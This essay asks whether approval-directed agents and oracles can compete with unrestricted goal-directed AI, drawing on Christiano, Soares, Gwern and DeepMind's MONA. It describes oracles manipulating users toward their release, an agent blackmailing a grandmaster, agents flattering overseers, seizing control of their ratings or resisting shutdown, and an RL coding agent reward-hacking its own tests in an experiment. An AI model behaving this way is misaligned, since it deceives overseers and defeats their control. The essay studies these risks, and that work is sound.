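# Can approval-directed agents and oracles compete with unrestricted goal-directed AI?

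## Approval-directed agents, oracles and what it means to compete

AI alignment is research on making AI systems act as people intend. Much of the worry in this field is about the *unrestricted goal-directed agent*, which chooses whatever plan it expects to bring about a target outcome, without needing anyone to understand or approve the steps. If the target differs from what the designers meant, the best plan for reaching it may involve deceiving them or preventing them from switching the agent off.

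Two proposals aim to get useful work out of AI without building an unrestricted goal-directed agent. An *approval-directed agent* takes the action that its *overseer* (a person, a group, or a person with AI assistance) would rate highest on consideration, and does not pursue an outcome of its own. An *oracle* only answers questions and leaves all action to others. Both are *bounded designs*. They give up some of the freedom that makes an unrestricted agent dangerous, but that freedom may also be what makes it useful. If a bounded design can tidy a spreadsheet but cannot take a research programme from first idea to working product, a company that needs the product has a reason to build an unrestricted agent instead.

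### Three decision rules

The designs differ in how they choose. A goal-directed agent has a function $U$ that scores outcomes, and it picks the action or plan with the best expected score:

$$a^* = \arg\max_a \; \mathbb{E}[\,U(\text{outcome}) \mid a\,]$$

Here $a$ can be a single move or a plan of ten thousand steps. A chess program is a harmless example. It plays the move with the best chance of winning, whether or not a grandmaster understands why.

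Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, put forward the approval-directed agent in December 2014, using two characters: a human called Hugh and an agent called Arthur. For each action available, Arthur estimates the rating Hugh would give if Hugh thought about that action at length, then takes the one with the highest expected rating:

$$a_t = \arg\max_a \; \mathbb{E}[\,R_{\text{Hugh}}(a) \mid \text{situation at step } t\,]$$

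In one version, Hugh has a few hours to rate the action from 0 to 1. Arthur uses a prediction of Hugh's rating, so Hugh might supply an actual rating only occasionally.

Arthur's rule counts only Hugh's rating of the action Arthur is considering, not ratings Hugh will give later. This matters because an agent that sought the largest total approval over the coming year would be a goal-directed agent with approval as its goal, and flattering or drugging Hugh might be an excellent plan for it.

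Hugh's ratings also have to reflect how bad each mistake would be, which already requires a fair amount from the overseer. Suppose Arthur thinks a bridge has a 1 percent chance of collapsing, and believes that Hugh knows for certain whether it will. If Hugh always gives 1 to the best action and 0 to everything else, driving across has an expected rating of 0.99 and a detour 0.01, so Arthur drives across. If Hugh instead gives the detour, say, 0.995 whether or not the bridge is sound, Arthur takes the detour.

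*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) describes an oracle as an AI that can take no actions besides answering questions. This definition limits how the system can act but doesn't specify its goals. Its answers still affect the world through the people who read them, and a knowledgeable enough oracle could persuade its users to give it more control. In the paper's simplest model, the oracle picks one output from a list. At least one output would eventually lead to its release, and release carries the highest reward, so any intelligent oracle would pick an output that leads to release. The paper's remedies change the scoring or the list of permitted answers. The best known is the *counterfactual oracle*, which can earn a score only when nobody reads its answer.

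### A project to run through the three designs

As a test case, AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision”*, imagines asking an AI to work out how to make automobile lidar cheaper. Lidar is a sensor that measures distances by bouncing laser light off its surroundings. The AI thinks, then prints a first step, which is to list the technical approaches and the parts each one needs. It thinks again and prints a smaller step, which is to search every paper and patent on the subject and sort them by approach. Every so often, a person audits a randomly chosen printout, and the verdict becomes a training signal.

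This could be extended into a six-month project that involves writing to suppliers, ordering prototypes and choosing a design before the money runs out.

An unrestricted goal-directed agent would aim for a working sensor below a certain price and choose whatever sequence of research, purchases and messages it expected to achieve that. It would explain a step to the engineers only if the explanation helped the plan.

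At each point, an approval-directed agent would take the step that the chief engineer would rate highest after studying it, without itself aiming to produce a sensor. Any long-term direction in the project would have to come from her judgment of which steps are promising.

An oracle would answer questions, such as which of several laser types will be cheapest to mass-produce, or whether a given housing will survive a hard winter. The engineers would decide what to ask and do the ordering, building and testing themselves.

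### Three horizons

"Long-horizon" can refer to at least three different lengths. The *task horizon* is how long the job takes. The *objective horizon* is how far ahead the agent's own goal extends. The *training horizon* is how far back through a sequence of actions training assigns credit for a reward.

The approval-directed lidar agent works on a long task, but its objective covers only a short time. Byrnes illustrates how odd this is with a thought experiment in which you write an email sincerely believing that the world will end just before you press Send, and that your boss will then meet you at the Pearly Gates and judge whether sending it looked like the right thing for the project. The world doesn't end, and you start the next email with the same belief. Even a lazy and disloyal employee differs from this agent, because they expect to see the boss next week.

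Conversely, an oracle might spend only one second on a question and still choose its answer to improve its chances of being released months later. Armstrong and O'Rourke worry about a series of answers, each harmless alone, that together let the oracle escape. They therefore require their *low-bandwidth oracle*, which chooses from a short list of permitted answers, to count only the reward from its next output.

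A training horizon is the span of an agent's past behavior that a single reward can adjust. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* distinguishes *outcome supervision*, which gives feedback on a final result, from *process supervision*, which gives feedback on each step of the reasoning. If the lidar developers reward an agent when the finished sensor works, and let that reward adjust everything the agent did over six months, the training horizon is six months. In the arrangement Byrnes describes, an auditor judges each proposed step before anyone carries it out, and the resulting update affects only the thinking the AI has done since its previous step, so the training horizon is one step even though the task still lasts six months.

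A reward can come long after an action without having to cover many actions. Someone who asks an oracle what a company's share price will be in three months must wait three months to score the reply, but the reward then applies to only one action, the reply.

Training an agent over a short horizon does not guarantee that it will care only about the short term. In a post now titled *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA*, Byrnes discusses MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval), a training method that rewards each step immediately, based on an overseer's forecast of how useful the step will be. He expects that a capable enough agent trained this way would probably still acquire some preferences about the further future. To predict what an auditor will like, the agent has to form expectations about where a step leads, because the auditor considers that too. An agent with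 its own aims about those consequences would, in ordinary circumstances, do well in audits, so the training would reinforce those aims. Byrnes bases this argument on how he thinks future systems will learn and reports no experiment. Others may reasonably doubt it, but it is enough to show that the way developers train a system is different from the rule the system ends up following.

So the three lengths can differ in principle. Whether bounded designs can compete depends largely on whether, in hard cases, a long task horizon forces the other two to be long. If it does, an approval-directed agent that finished the lidar project would have become a goal-directed agent along the way. Otherwise, a system that never plans beyond its next step could produce six months of good work.

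### What it means to compete

"Competitive" is also ambiguous, and the usual definitions come from Hubinger (2020), *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*. *Training competitiveness* is whether a team with a reasonable lead over its rivals could use the training procedure without losing its whole lead. *Performance competitiveness* is whether the system, if training succeeds, would fill the economic niches for which people want advanced AI. Hubinger asks both questions because a proposal to do nothing is safe, in the sense that it causes no catastrophe itself, but helps nobody.

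He applied both tests to a close relative of the approval-directed agent, a scheme that trains a model to win the approval of a human who can consult a copy of the model. Judging behaviour is generally easier than producing it, so approval may carry more information than a comparison with what a human would have done, which may make training faster. He thought performance could be better or worse. The model might produce ideas that no human would have had but that a human can recognise as good, or ideas that sound convincing but turn out to be worthless. Developers will notice bad ideas that fail quickly, but if the failures take months to appear, as they could in a six-month hardware project, the system will look more competitive than it is.

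*Microscope AI* is the closest item on Hubinger's list to an oracle. People study the inside of a predictive model to learn what it has learned about the world, and the model itself takes no actions. Hubinger thought performance was perhaps the biggest uncertainty about this approach. When the valuable decisions are few and large, such as a chief executive's, keeping a human in the loop costs little, and the buyer may only need that human to be better informed. When the decisions are small and too numerous to hire people to make them affordably, microscope AI doesn't help. The same reasoning applies to an oracle on the lidar project, which could be well worth its price for choosing the laser but nearly useless for making thousands of small adjustments to a circuit layout.

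Hubinger and colleagues later changed the performance test. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) counts a proposal as a failure if other AI systems would easily outcompete it, whereas the 2020 wording measures a system against a particular use. If, for example, a bounded design halves the cost of a lidar unit in nine months and a competitor's unrestricted agent does the same in three, the bounded design may pass the 2020 test because it has filled the niche, but fail the 2023 test because its rival was faster.

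The *performance cost* of a safer design is the useful work a developer gives up by choosing it. Much of the literature calls this the alignment tax. Byrnes defines it by comparing two companies. The head of Team A insists on the safer method, the head of Team B lets the staff build the most powerful AI they can, and the tax is how much more powerful Team B's system turns out to be. If $W_U$ is the useful work an unrestricted agent would do with given resources and $W_B$ is the work a bounded design would do with the same resources, the performance cost is $W_U - W_B$.

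Estimates of this quantity vary widely, and one person may give very different estimates for different systems. Byrnes thought in 2023 that it might be zero or even negative for the systems of that time and infinite for far more capable ones, meaning that the bounded system could do nothing significant. He based the second guess on his picture of future AI as learning by reinforcement, roughly as a human brain does within a lifetime, and warned that the guess might not apply to systems built on language models.

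To *match* an unrestricted agent, a bounded design must perform about as well on every task that matters, but to be *good enough to adopt*, it only needs to do enough work that a developer would choose it after weighing price, legal liability and the risk of an accident. The second bar is lower, and how much lower depends on what rivals are doing. In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger and colleagues deliberately aimed below parity. Their method draws on an AI's predictions of what humans would do, so they accepted a ceiling at roughly what a group of very capable people could achieve under perfect conditions in, say, five years. They hoped this would be enough for the job they cared about most, helping to align the next generation of models.

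### Where current systems fall, and who disagrees

Today's commercial agents are mixtures that fit none of the three definitions exactly. Developers first train a language model to predict text, mostly written by humans. They then train it further with human ratings of its replies, which resemble approval, and with *reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards*, which rewards outcomes that a program can check, such as whether code passes its tests. Doom Debates' *Interview with Steven Byrnes on his mainline takeoff* discusses this last step as a "thin layer" of consequentialism, meaning the selection of acts for their results. How thick the layer has become is disputed. In use, the same product may answer a question like an oracle, ask permission before one command and run the next twenty without asking. Its commercial success is therefore weak evidence for or against any of the pure designs.

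Five positions on the question have serious defenders. Some argue that long tasks need an agent that pursues outcomes, because real projects keep producing surprises and only a system that steers toward the result will get past them all. Christiano argues that an overseer's approval can supply the foresight, so an agent that only looks for the best-rated next action gets most of the benefits of goal-direction. A third group would split long tasks into short ones that people can do and check separately; Stuhlmüller and Byun, who built the research assistant Elicit, make this case in *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*. Defenders of oracles think good answers to well-chosen questions are so valuable that the AI need not act at all. Others would leave long-range planning to humans, because they think people with strong short-horizon AI tools can compete with an AI that plans years ahead.

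## The case that long tasks need an agent that pursues outcomes

The most pessimistic view of bounded designs is that they cannot finish long, difficult projects without ceasing to be bounded. In the lidar project, a supplier may close, a prototype may crack in the cold, or a rival may patent the best laser. On this view, a system that can reliably get past such setbacks is already pursuing the sensor as an outcome, even if its designers call it bounded.

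### Getting past obstacles

The best-known statement of this view is *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*, a November 2023 post by Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. Soares observes that the AI of that time did poorly on long-horizon tasks, such as novel large-scale engineering, and showed little behavior that looked like desire. He claims that these are more or less the same fact.

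Soares says an AI wants an outcome "in the behaviorist sense" if it brings that outcome about from many starting points and despite many kinds of obstacle, regardless of its feelings or inner workings. He paraphrases an example from Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's co-founder. Nobody would say that a blender wants to blend apples, but people might if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in.

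Soares argues that the world is large and surprising, so any long plan will run into trouble that its maker did not foresee. A system that drifts to a new target whenever this happens won't reliably hit its original one, so a system that does must keep turning back toward the same target. This is what Soares means by wanting. He says the point seems almost tautological. He also treats wanting as a matter of degree, and thinks a chess program already has some, since it reaches checkmate however its opponent plays.

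Soares's second claim, for which he admits he gives even less argument, is that a system may end up with a different target from the one its developers trained it toward. Evolution selected humans for leaving descendants, but humans came to want good meals and admiring friends, and then invented birth control. If an AI goes wrong in the same way, its skill at removing obstacles becomes dangerous, because an attempt to switch it off is another obstacle. If both claims hold, a bounded system that matched an unrestricted agent would share the trait that makes such an agent dangerous.

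Yudkowsky and Soares repeated the case in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and its online supplement. One page of the supplement, *The Road to Wanting*, explains why evolution kept producing animals that behave as if they want things. The entomologist Jean-Henri Fabre watched a digger wasp drag a cricket to her burrow and go in to inspect it. While she was inside, he moved the cricket a few inches away. She dragged it back and inspected the burrow again, and Fabre reported getting the same result forty times. In another colony, a wasp pulled the cricket straight in after two or three rounds. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that performance improves at each stage from a fixed routine to a mind that models the world, predicts consequences and searches for plans. They compare a driver who has memorized a series of turns with one who has learned the street map and can work out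 a route between any two points.

The driver example shows why planning is useful, but it also shows a gap in the argument, because an agent can be good at planning without having a fixed goal of its own. A taxi driver who knows the whole city will take one passenger to the airport and the next to the hospital, and will use the same skill to get around roadworks on both trips. Training that produces excellent planning might produce a system with a fixed goal of its own, or it might produce one that pursues whatever goal its user gives it.

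Yudkowsky and Soares think commercial pressure works against the taxi. *Can we just train AIs to be more passive and docile?*, another page of the supplement, notes that laboratories have had AIs that acted a bit lazy and retrained them to push harder. Harder jobs, such as developing medical cures, require more initiative, so developers will train for more of it. In *Aren't AIs just tools?* they cite measurements by METR, an organization that tracks the length of tasks AI systems can complete, and argue that longer tasks need more initiative. But METR defines a task's length as the time a skilled human would need, so its results measure initiative only if longer tasks do need more of it.

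By these measurements, Soares's starting point is also out of date. By May 2026, METR estimated that the strongest model it had tested had about a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a skilled person at least 16 hours, and it considered its measurements unreliable beyond that length. Christiano raised the difficulty in 2023, in the comments under Soares's post. He wrote that AI systems were handling increasingly long tasks, and that if they still did not seem to want things, people who had expected wanting to arrive with that ability should change their minds at least a little.

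The word "want" has drawn objections. *Resources for Chapter 3*, from the same supplement, says the word refers only to behavior that reliably steers toward certain outcomes, anticipates obstacles and adapts to change. *Computers Don't Want* (2025), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, grants that a crafty AI bent on destroying humanity could do it, but questions whether people should reason about AI as though it had preferences.

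### A plan too large to write down

People could avoid building a system that pursues anything by asking an oracle for the whole plan and carrying it out themselves. Soares answered this suggestion in an earlier comment, which a reader quoted under the 2023 post.

Suppose the lidar project needs 12 experiments, each with 10 possible results, and the best choice of experiment always depends on the results so far. A complete plan written on the first day has to cover

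$$10^{12} = 1{,}000{,}000{,}000{,}000$$

possible series of results. Someone who read one branch per second would need more than 31,000 years to read it.

Storing a plan that covers every branch is only part of the problem. Soares points out that the right response to a surprising result is often to think hard about it, and perhaps to reorganize one's whole understanding of the subject. Planning for every branch in advance would mean doing that thinking for a trillion possible histories, nearly all of which will never happen. Soares describes a reasoner as a way of compressing a plan. A short instruction like "do some science and digest the results" can replace all those branches, but only if someone or something is there to do the digesting.

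Soares concludes that an oracle asked for such a plan has four possible outputs. It can report that it found no plan, or that it ran out of time and memory, and in both cases it is practically useless. It can print a plan that involves switching on another reasoning system to run the project in real time, and then people have to make that system safe. Or it can ask for each new observation and return one action at a time, and by default nobody will understand those actions. In that case the oracle is running the project, and Soares thinks calling it an "oracle" only makes people less worried than they should be.

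Stuart Armstrong, who co-wrote the oracle paper discussed earlier, had used a different argument to reach the plan that switches on another system. In *Tools want to become agents*, he notes that the most powerful resource an AI's owner has may be the AI itself. In that case, the best plan it can offer for almost any goal is to turn it into an agent with that goal. A subtler plan might have people consult the AI often and always follow its advice. The argument depends on the AI searching through every kind of plan, including plans about itself. One of Armstrong's commenters remarked that someone who asks Google Maps the way to Tunbridge Wells doesn't get directions to Timbuktu, and a route planner like that searches only through roads.

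Soares had commented that no oracle could list all the moves at the start of a chess game. Readers of his comment debated whether an oracle could write a book of ordinary length that would let a beginner beat Magnus Carlsen, the former world champion. One calculated that even if each move in a 40-move line had a 98 percent chance of being played, the game would follow the whole line only about 45 percent of the time, since $0.98^{40} \approx 0.45$. Carlsen could also play an odd move that the book didn't cover. Another reader hoped that the book could teach a hundred powerful new concepts instead of listing moves. Concepts cover far more positions than lists, but the beginner has to apply them during the game, so the beginner does much of the planning instead of the oracle.

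An oracle's disadvantage on a long task depends on how many surprises come up and how much each one changes what to do next. Building a factory to a proven design may need few revisions. Soares himself allowed that enough high-speed trial and error might cure cancer without anything clever running in real time. But he is right that no one can write the whole plan in advance for new science, where each result changes the next question.

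### Asking again after every result

However, the oracle doesn't have to plan for the trillion branches if the engineers come back after each experiment. They ask what to test first, run the test, report the result and ask again. That takes 12 queries, and the oracle only has to account for results that actually occurred. A commenter under the 2023 post asked why this would not work, and said that asking once and asking many times did not seem to have very different properties. Soares had already listed this arrangement among his four outputs, and the dispute is over whether it brings back all the dangers of an agent, as he said.

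Christiano thought Soares was using "want" in two senses. In the first, a system wants a result if, when someone asks for that result, it proposes good strategies and changes them when obstacles appear. Language models already did this. The usual arguments about AI risk depend on the second sense, in which a system has aims that people cannot control or test. If changing the prompt changes the aim, people can control it. Christiano would check this by asking the system which action would produce the most X, then which would produce the most Y, and seeing whether it still pursues the same outcome.

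In the lidar project, the engineers might spend the spring asking an oracle how to make the sensor cheaper, then lose their funding and ask how to close the project down. A system that only works out which actions lead to which results would explain how to cancel the orders, but one with a lasting aim of its own might give subtly bad advice to keep the project going. Either system could have given good advice about lasers for months, so that advice wouldn't show the engineers which kind they had.

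Another commenter used Soares's chess example to argue against him. A chess program makes excellent long plans, but if its opponent tips over the board it does nothing, because it doesn't represent the physical board. If such a program counts as wanting something, then we can't predict much about how an AI will behave in the world from the fact that it wants things. Otherwise, a system can plan far ahead without wanting anything.

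One commenter defended Soares by stating a view he only partly shared. He described a language model connected to a simple program that repeatedly asks it for the next step, carries the step out and reports what happened. Someone who examined the model alone might find no goal, but the model and program together would keep steering toward a result. He added that competition would push people to let this system remove more and more obstacles itself, until it became dangerous without anyone having trained a model to have goals. Another defender argued that a want people can see and control is still a want, and that whether future wants will stay visible is a separate question. Christiano replied that, if this was all Soares meant, it would be clearer to show people examples of language-model agents achieving goals and warn that they were getting more competent. The defender said he already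 made almost exactly that pitch.

The defenders are right that a system built around an oracle can be goal-directed even if the oracle itself has no lasting goal. If software queries the oracle at every step for the action that would maximize the expected amount of X, and automatically carries out the answer, the system follows the goal-directed decision rule one step at a time. Querying an oracle repeatedly is thus no protection by itself. Protection depends on who chooses the target, whether anyone can refuse a step, and what question the oracle answers. A team that instead asks which next test the chief engineer would rate highest has built something closer to an approval-directed agent, even though the software may be almost identical.

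A bad step can be hard to recognize and refuse. In a related exchange, a commenter imagined asking an oracle for the plan most likely to beat a grandmaster. The oracle's first instruction is to ask the grandmaster how his trip to Madrid went, then return for further instructions. The grandmaster realizes that his opponent knows about an affair, and deliberately loses. Nobody who read the instruction by itself would see a threat in it. A chess engine would never suggest this because it searches only moves on the board, but an oracle that helps with suppliers and patents has to search much more widely.

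The commenter who proposed repeated queries also compared the arrangement to a corporation, which can pursue a goal for years although most of its employees are trying to satisfy a boss. Someone objected that this still involves wanting, passed up through the layers of management. He agreed, but doubted that the wants had to be long-term, and thought that how far ahead they reached made a great deal of difference to the danger. His example was an AI that does a six-month job but is trained on human ratings of one hour of work at a time. Most corporations do have somebody near the top who cares where the company will be in five years, so the comparison works best for an arrangement in which a person has the long-term goal and the AI's goals are short-term.

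He also thought two sources of reassurance would be lost if reinforcement learning came to supply most of an agent's power. People had written the prompts and programs that kept the language-model agents of 2023 on target, and they could read the agents' intermediate goals in their written reasoning.

### Gwern's case for agents

Customers may prefer an agent even if a bounded system can do the work. The pseudonymous writer Gwern argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that they will, because agents are better at acting and the freedom to act also makes them better at learning and thinking. His essay is about *tool AI*, a term he traces to Holden Karnofsky, who used Google Maps as his example. A tool AI is close to an oracle. It works out which action scores best and shows the result to a person, while an agent takes the action itself.

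Gwern's point about acting rests on Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that speeding up one part of a process helps less and less as the other parts take up a larger share of the time. If human oversight accounts for half the delay in a trading system's decisions, improving the software can't make the system more than twice as fast.

The same arithmetic applies to an overseer who reviews every step. If the AI needs $c$ minutes to produce a step and the reviewer needs $h$ minutes to check it, an agent that skips the review is faster by a factor of

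$$\frac{h + c}{c} = 1 + \frac{h}{c}$$

If the AI takes 20 minutes to do a step and the reviewer takes 20 minutes to check it, an agent that skips review is twice as fast. If the AI becomes ten times faster and the reviewer does not, a step takes 22 minutes with review and 2 without, so the agent is 11 times as fast. The relative slowdown from reviewing every step therefore grows as AI gets faster, unless reviewing gets faster too. The difference is smaller for physical work. If every step of the lidar project includes a three-week wait for a prototype, a 20-minute review adds very little to the total time. Gwern's argument is therefore strongest for trading and software, and weaker for projects limited by the speed of laboratories and factories.

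People in the loop can also make the work worse. In "advanced chess", where humans play with computer help, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the computer to catch blunders. Later they mostly picked from the computer's suggestions. By around 2007, Gwern writes, human mistakes increasingly decided games, including clicks on the wrong square. Chess gives quick, clear results, so players could see when they had become a liability. A chief engineer choosing between two research directions may never find out whether she should have deferred to the machine, so firms may keep people in such roles for longer, whether or not that is justified.

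Gwern's argument about learning begins with a short proof. An agent that takes no action except to communicate is a tool, so the best agent can always do at least as well as the best tool, and better wherever acting helps. Gwern notes that this assumes the agent has enough data to learn when to stop acting and a long enough horizon for exploring to be worthwhile. The proof compares the best possible system of each kind, but it does not show how much better the best agent is or how likely developers are to find an agent that knows when to stop acting.

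To show that the difference is large, he points to *active learning*, in which a system chooses which examples to learn from. In a simple case, this reduces the number of examples needed to get the error below $\varepsilon$ from roughly $1/\varepsilon$ to roughly $\log(1/\varepsilon)$. Suppose the engineers want to know the temperature at which a lidar housing cracks, to within a thousandth of the possible range. They would need on the order of a thousand tests if they picked temperatures at random, but only ten if each test halved the remaining range, because $2^{10} = 1{,}024$. He also cites AlphaGo, a Go program that first learned to predict human players' moves, then rose from professional to superhuman strength by playing against itself and exploring positions that appeared in no human game.

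These gains are real, but most of them do not require an unrestricted agent. Gwern counts many of a system's internal choices as actions, such as which part of an input to attend to or how long to keep computing, and an oracle can make all of these before it answers. AlphaGo practiced inside a game that a computer can simulate exactly, so it did not have to act in the outside world to learn. An oracle could also tell the engineers which temperature to test next, and they would still need only ten tests. They would lose the time it takes to read each request and set up the equipment, and by Amdahl's law those steps would limit the overall speedup.

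Some skills seem to need direct practice. Gwern imagines a dataset of random robot-arm movements, which would probably contain no successful grips. A system learning to grip has to try a movement, adjust it and try again many times, and no engineer is going to approve each movement. Gwern grants that agents are harder to build and can take much more computation to train, and that law and the fear of rare disasters may slow their adoption, but he expects the pressure to adopt agents to continue.

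### Which version of the claim survives

At his boldest, Soares says that success at long tasks without wanting would be a contradiction, or at least an extreme surprise. This is true if "wanting" can belong to a whole arrangement of people and machines. In that sense, a construction company wants to finish its bridge, and a lidar team with an oracle wants a cheap sensor. But then the claim doesn't rule out bounded designs, because the people can hold the lasting aim. To rule them out, Soares would need to show that the AI itself must hold that aim, and this doesn't follow from the need to get past obstacles or from the impossibility of writing the plan in advance.

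Attempts to settle the matter by prediction have made little progress. Christiano asked for a task that AI could not do until it wanted things. One of Soares's defenders offered an earlier suggestion of his: train a model only on data from before 1990 and see whether it came up with certain later ideas about what superintelligent machines should do. That would be a good test of original thought, but a model could pass it without wanting anything. A critic gave a 70 percent chance that, by December 2025, AI would write novels that judges would prefer at least half the time to a random novel from an American bookstore. The critic thought an AI could do this while remaining about as tool-like as GPT-4. The reply was that nobody knew how to measure "tool-like", and that this was almost the whole disagreement.

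Byrnes accepts that long-horizon skill is linked to wanting, but he doesn't think this settles much. In a later review of Soares's post, he lists three ways to avoid the danger. An AI could also want to act with integrity, strongly enough to override its other aims. Its wants could be designed so that betraying its makers never became attractive to it. Or people could decline to build AI that pursues long-horizon goals on its own, for instance by using oracles and keeping humans in the loop, despite the economic pressure to build it.

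The case against bounded designs is strongest for long tasks, where something has to remember the target and change course when a supplier closes or a prototype cracks. If the AI doesn't do this, people must, and they have to be quick enough to keep up and skilled enough to tell a good change of course from a bad one. Both demands become harder to meet as the AI improves. People can also always turn the bounded system into an agent. One of Soares's commenters expected this to happen rapidly with any oracle, since agents are useful and the conversion is not very complicated. A bounded design can do long tasks in principle, but the size of its disadvantage depends on how much foresight its overseer has.

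## The case that an overseer's approval can supply the foresight

An approval-directed agent doesn't need foresight of its own if its overseer has enough. The chief engineer on the lidar project may know from experience that running a freezing test on a prototype this week will save a month of redesign in the winter. If she rates the test highly, the agent runs it. Defenders have to explain what happens when she wouldn't recognize the best next step as good.

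### The ceiling, and how Christiano would raise it

Christiano conceded the problem when he proposed approval-directed agents. In Arbital's copy of his *Approval directed agents*, he says that the agent, Arthur, acts only on what looks good to both himself and his overseer, Hugh, so the quality of Arthur's decisions is limited by whichever of them is less able. In chess, Arthur would make the moves Hugh thinks are good, even when an ideal program would make better ones. Once Arthur can see further ahead than Hugh, making Arthur cleverer does not improve his play.

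Hugh may want Arthur anyway. Arthur works from predictions of Hugh's ratings, so one Hugh can oversee many Arthurs at once without being present. The predictions can also assume that Hugh has hours to consider a choice he would really have to make in a minute. A lidar company would probably be glad to have a hundred agents that each worked as well as its chief engineer does on a good day, even if none of them ever surprised her.

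Christiano would raise the ceiling itself by strengthening the overseer and the agent together. Arthur helps Hugh evaluate actions, Hugh uses that help to oversee a more capable Arthur, and they repeat the process. On the lidar project, an early agent might check calculations and find patents so that the engineer could judge a later agent's proposals that she could not have judged alone. The ceiling rises with each round only if Arthur's help improves Hugh's judgment. If Arthur's advice is subtly wrong, Hugh may carry the error into the next round.

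Hugh accepts a ceiling, but he gets an agent with less reason to manipulate him. In an example from the early discussion of the proposal, action X, perhaps flattery, would make Hugh raise all his ratings by 0.2, but he rates action Y 0.1 higher than X whether or not anyone has flattered him. Arthur does Y, because flattery raises both ratings equally without changing their order. An agent that maximized the total of its ratings over ten steps would do X, because it would lose 0.1 now and gain 0.2 on each of the nine later ratings.

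The argument is weaker for an action that would let Arthur set his own ratings. If Arthur expects to seize control and then give the seizure the highest rating, that expectation could lead him to do both. Arthur has no built-in drive to do this, but his designers would still have to rule it out.

### How MONA changes the reward

In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind turned a similar idea into a training method meant to prevent *reward hacking*, which is earning a high reward through behavior the designers would not want if they understood it. A chatbot can do this in a single reply by telling a user what he wants to hear. A multi-step hack needs at least two steps that earn the reward together but would not earn it separately. Such hacks are harder for people to catch, partly because an early step can spoil the evaluation of a later one.

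Farquhar and colleagues picture a spotlight that covers the strategies human experts can understand. Much research on oversight aims to widen the spotlight so that people can tell good behavior from bad in more cases, while MONA is designed to keep the agent to strategies that experts can understand.

Ordinary reinforcement learning trains the agent to choose the action $a_i$ that maximizes

$$r(s_i,a_i)+\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{j=i+1}^{T}\gamma^{\,j-i}\,r(s_j,a_j)\right]$$

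Here $s_i$ is the situation at step $i$, $r$ is the reward for a step, $T$ is the last step, and $\gamma$ is a number up to 1 that can make distant rewards count for less. The sum carries later rewards back to earlier actions, and this is how the agent learns to plan. MONA removes the sum and puts the overseer's forecast in its place:

$$r^I(s_i,a_i)+r^A(s_i,a_i)$$

The term $r^I$ is the step's immediate reward. The term $r^A$ is the approval, an estimate of how much the step has improved the prospects for the rest of the task. The agent can therefore learn to take actions whose benefits arrive six months later, but only if the overseer expects those benefits. For a neural network, the change to the training code is modest. Developers let the agent run through the whole task, split the record into one-step episodes, add the approval to each, and apply the usual update.

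Suppose the lidar agent builds a test rig in January and picks a laser in June. The engineer would give an accurate rig 0.8 and a rig that exaggerates the range of cheap lasers 0.7, because the second one looks slightly clumsy to her. In June, the accurate rig leads to a measured score of 0.5 and the biased rig to 1.0. Ignoring discounting, the totals under ordinary reinforcement learning are $0.8+0.5=1.3$ and $0.7+1.0=1.7$, so the agent learns to build the biased rig. Under MONA, only the 0.8 and 0.7 count toward the January choice, so the agent learns to build the accurate one. The engineer doesn't need to notice the bias, as long as she has no particular reason to prefer the biased rig.

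Farquhar and colleagues prove a general version of this using a causal diagram. In ordinary reinforcement learning, arrows run from each action through all later situations to all later rewards, so the agent can gain by controlling any of them. Under MONA, the chain stops at the current step's reward and approval. The agent still has an incentive to influence that approval, for example by making a step sound more useful than it is. If it persuades the engineer to give the biased rig an approval of 0.9, MONA will train it to build that rig.

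There is also a version between the two objectives, which looks $M$ steps ahead:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{j=i}^{i+M}\gamma^{\,j-i}\,r^I(s_j,a_j)+r^A(s_{i+M+1},a_{i+M+1})\right]$$

The agent learns from actual rewards within that window and relies on the overseer's estimate for everything beyond it. If the window covers the whole task, this is ordinary reinforcement learning. Lengthening the window usually makes the agent more capable and gives it more opportunities for hacks, but Farquhar and colleagues could not prove that this always holds. In a small decision problem they constructed, an agent that looks one step ahead earns 91 points and an agent that looks two steps ahead earns −91. An agent with a short window can also stumble into the first half of a long hack if that half looks good by itself. Farquhar and colleagues consider this much less dangerous than training the agent to search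 for hacks.

Two further proofs concern how capable the agent could be. MONA produces an optimal agent if the approval equals the exact value of acting optimally from the next situation onward. If the approval instead equals the value of having a given expert act from there, the agent earns at least as much as the expert. This is because at each step the agent picks the action that would be best if the expert took over afterward, and the expert's own action is always one of the options.

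This bears on Christiano's claim that an approval-directed agent, unlike an imitator, need not perform much worse than a reinforcement learner. A perfect imitator of the chief engineer only equals her, while an agent that seeks her approval can take a step she wouldn't have thought of but can see is good. The proof supports the comparison with imitators, but it doesn't show how close the agent comes to a reinforcement learner's performance. It also assumes an overseer who knows the exact value of every situation, which no engineer does.

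### Hidden shortcuts in code and loans

In their first experiment, Farquhar and colleagues used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, on programming problems written in plain English. They told it to act as a bad programmer so that training would have room to improve it. The agent first wrote ten tests for a problem, and a fixed copy of the model graded whether each test was valid and correct, but not whether the tests covered the problem. The agent then wrote a program and earned a reward based on how many of its own tests the program passed, with a small penalty for long code.

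MONA and ordinary reinforcement learning used the same rewards, but under MONA the reward for the program changed only how the agent wrote programs. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, it also changed how the agent wrote tests. The team ran each method ten times, using 649 problems for training and 500 for evaluation.

After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent was cheating heavily. Asked to sort a list of numbers, it wrote the same test ten times, using the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, which is already in order. Its program returned the list unchanged and passed every test. The MONA agent called Python's sorting function. Later in training, the ordinary agent settled on repeating one test ten times and writing a program that always returned the same answer.

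In this case, the agent trained with MONA, the safer method, earned less of the measured reward than the ordinary agent, but its programs did better on a separate set of high-quality tests. Much of the ordinary agent's extra reward came from cheating. Developers who compared the two training curves would therefore have chosen the agent that wrote worse programs.

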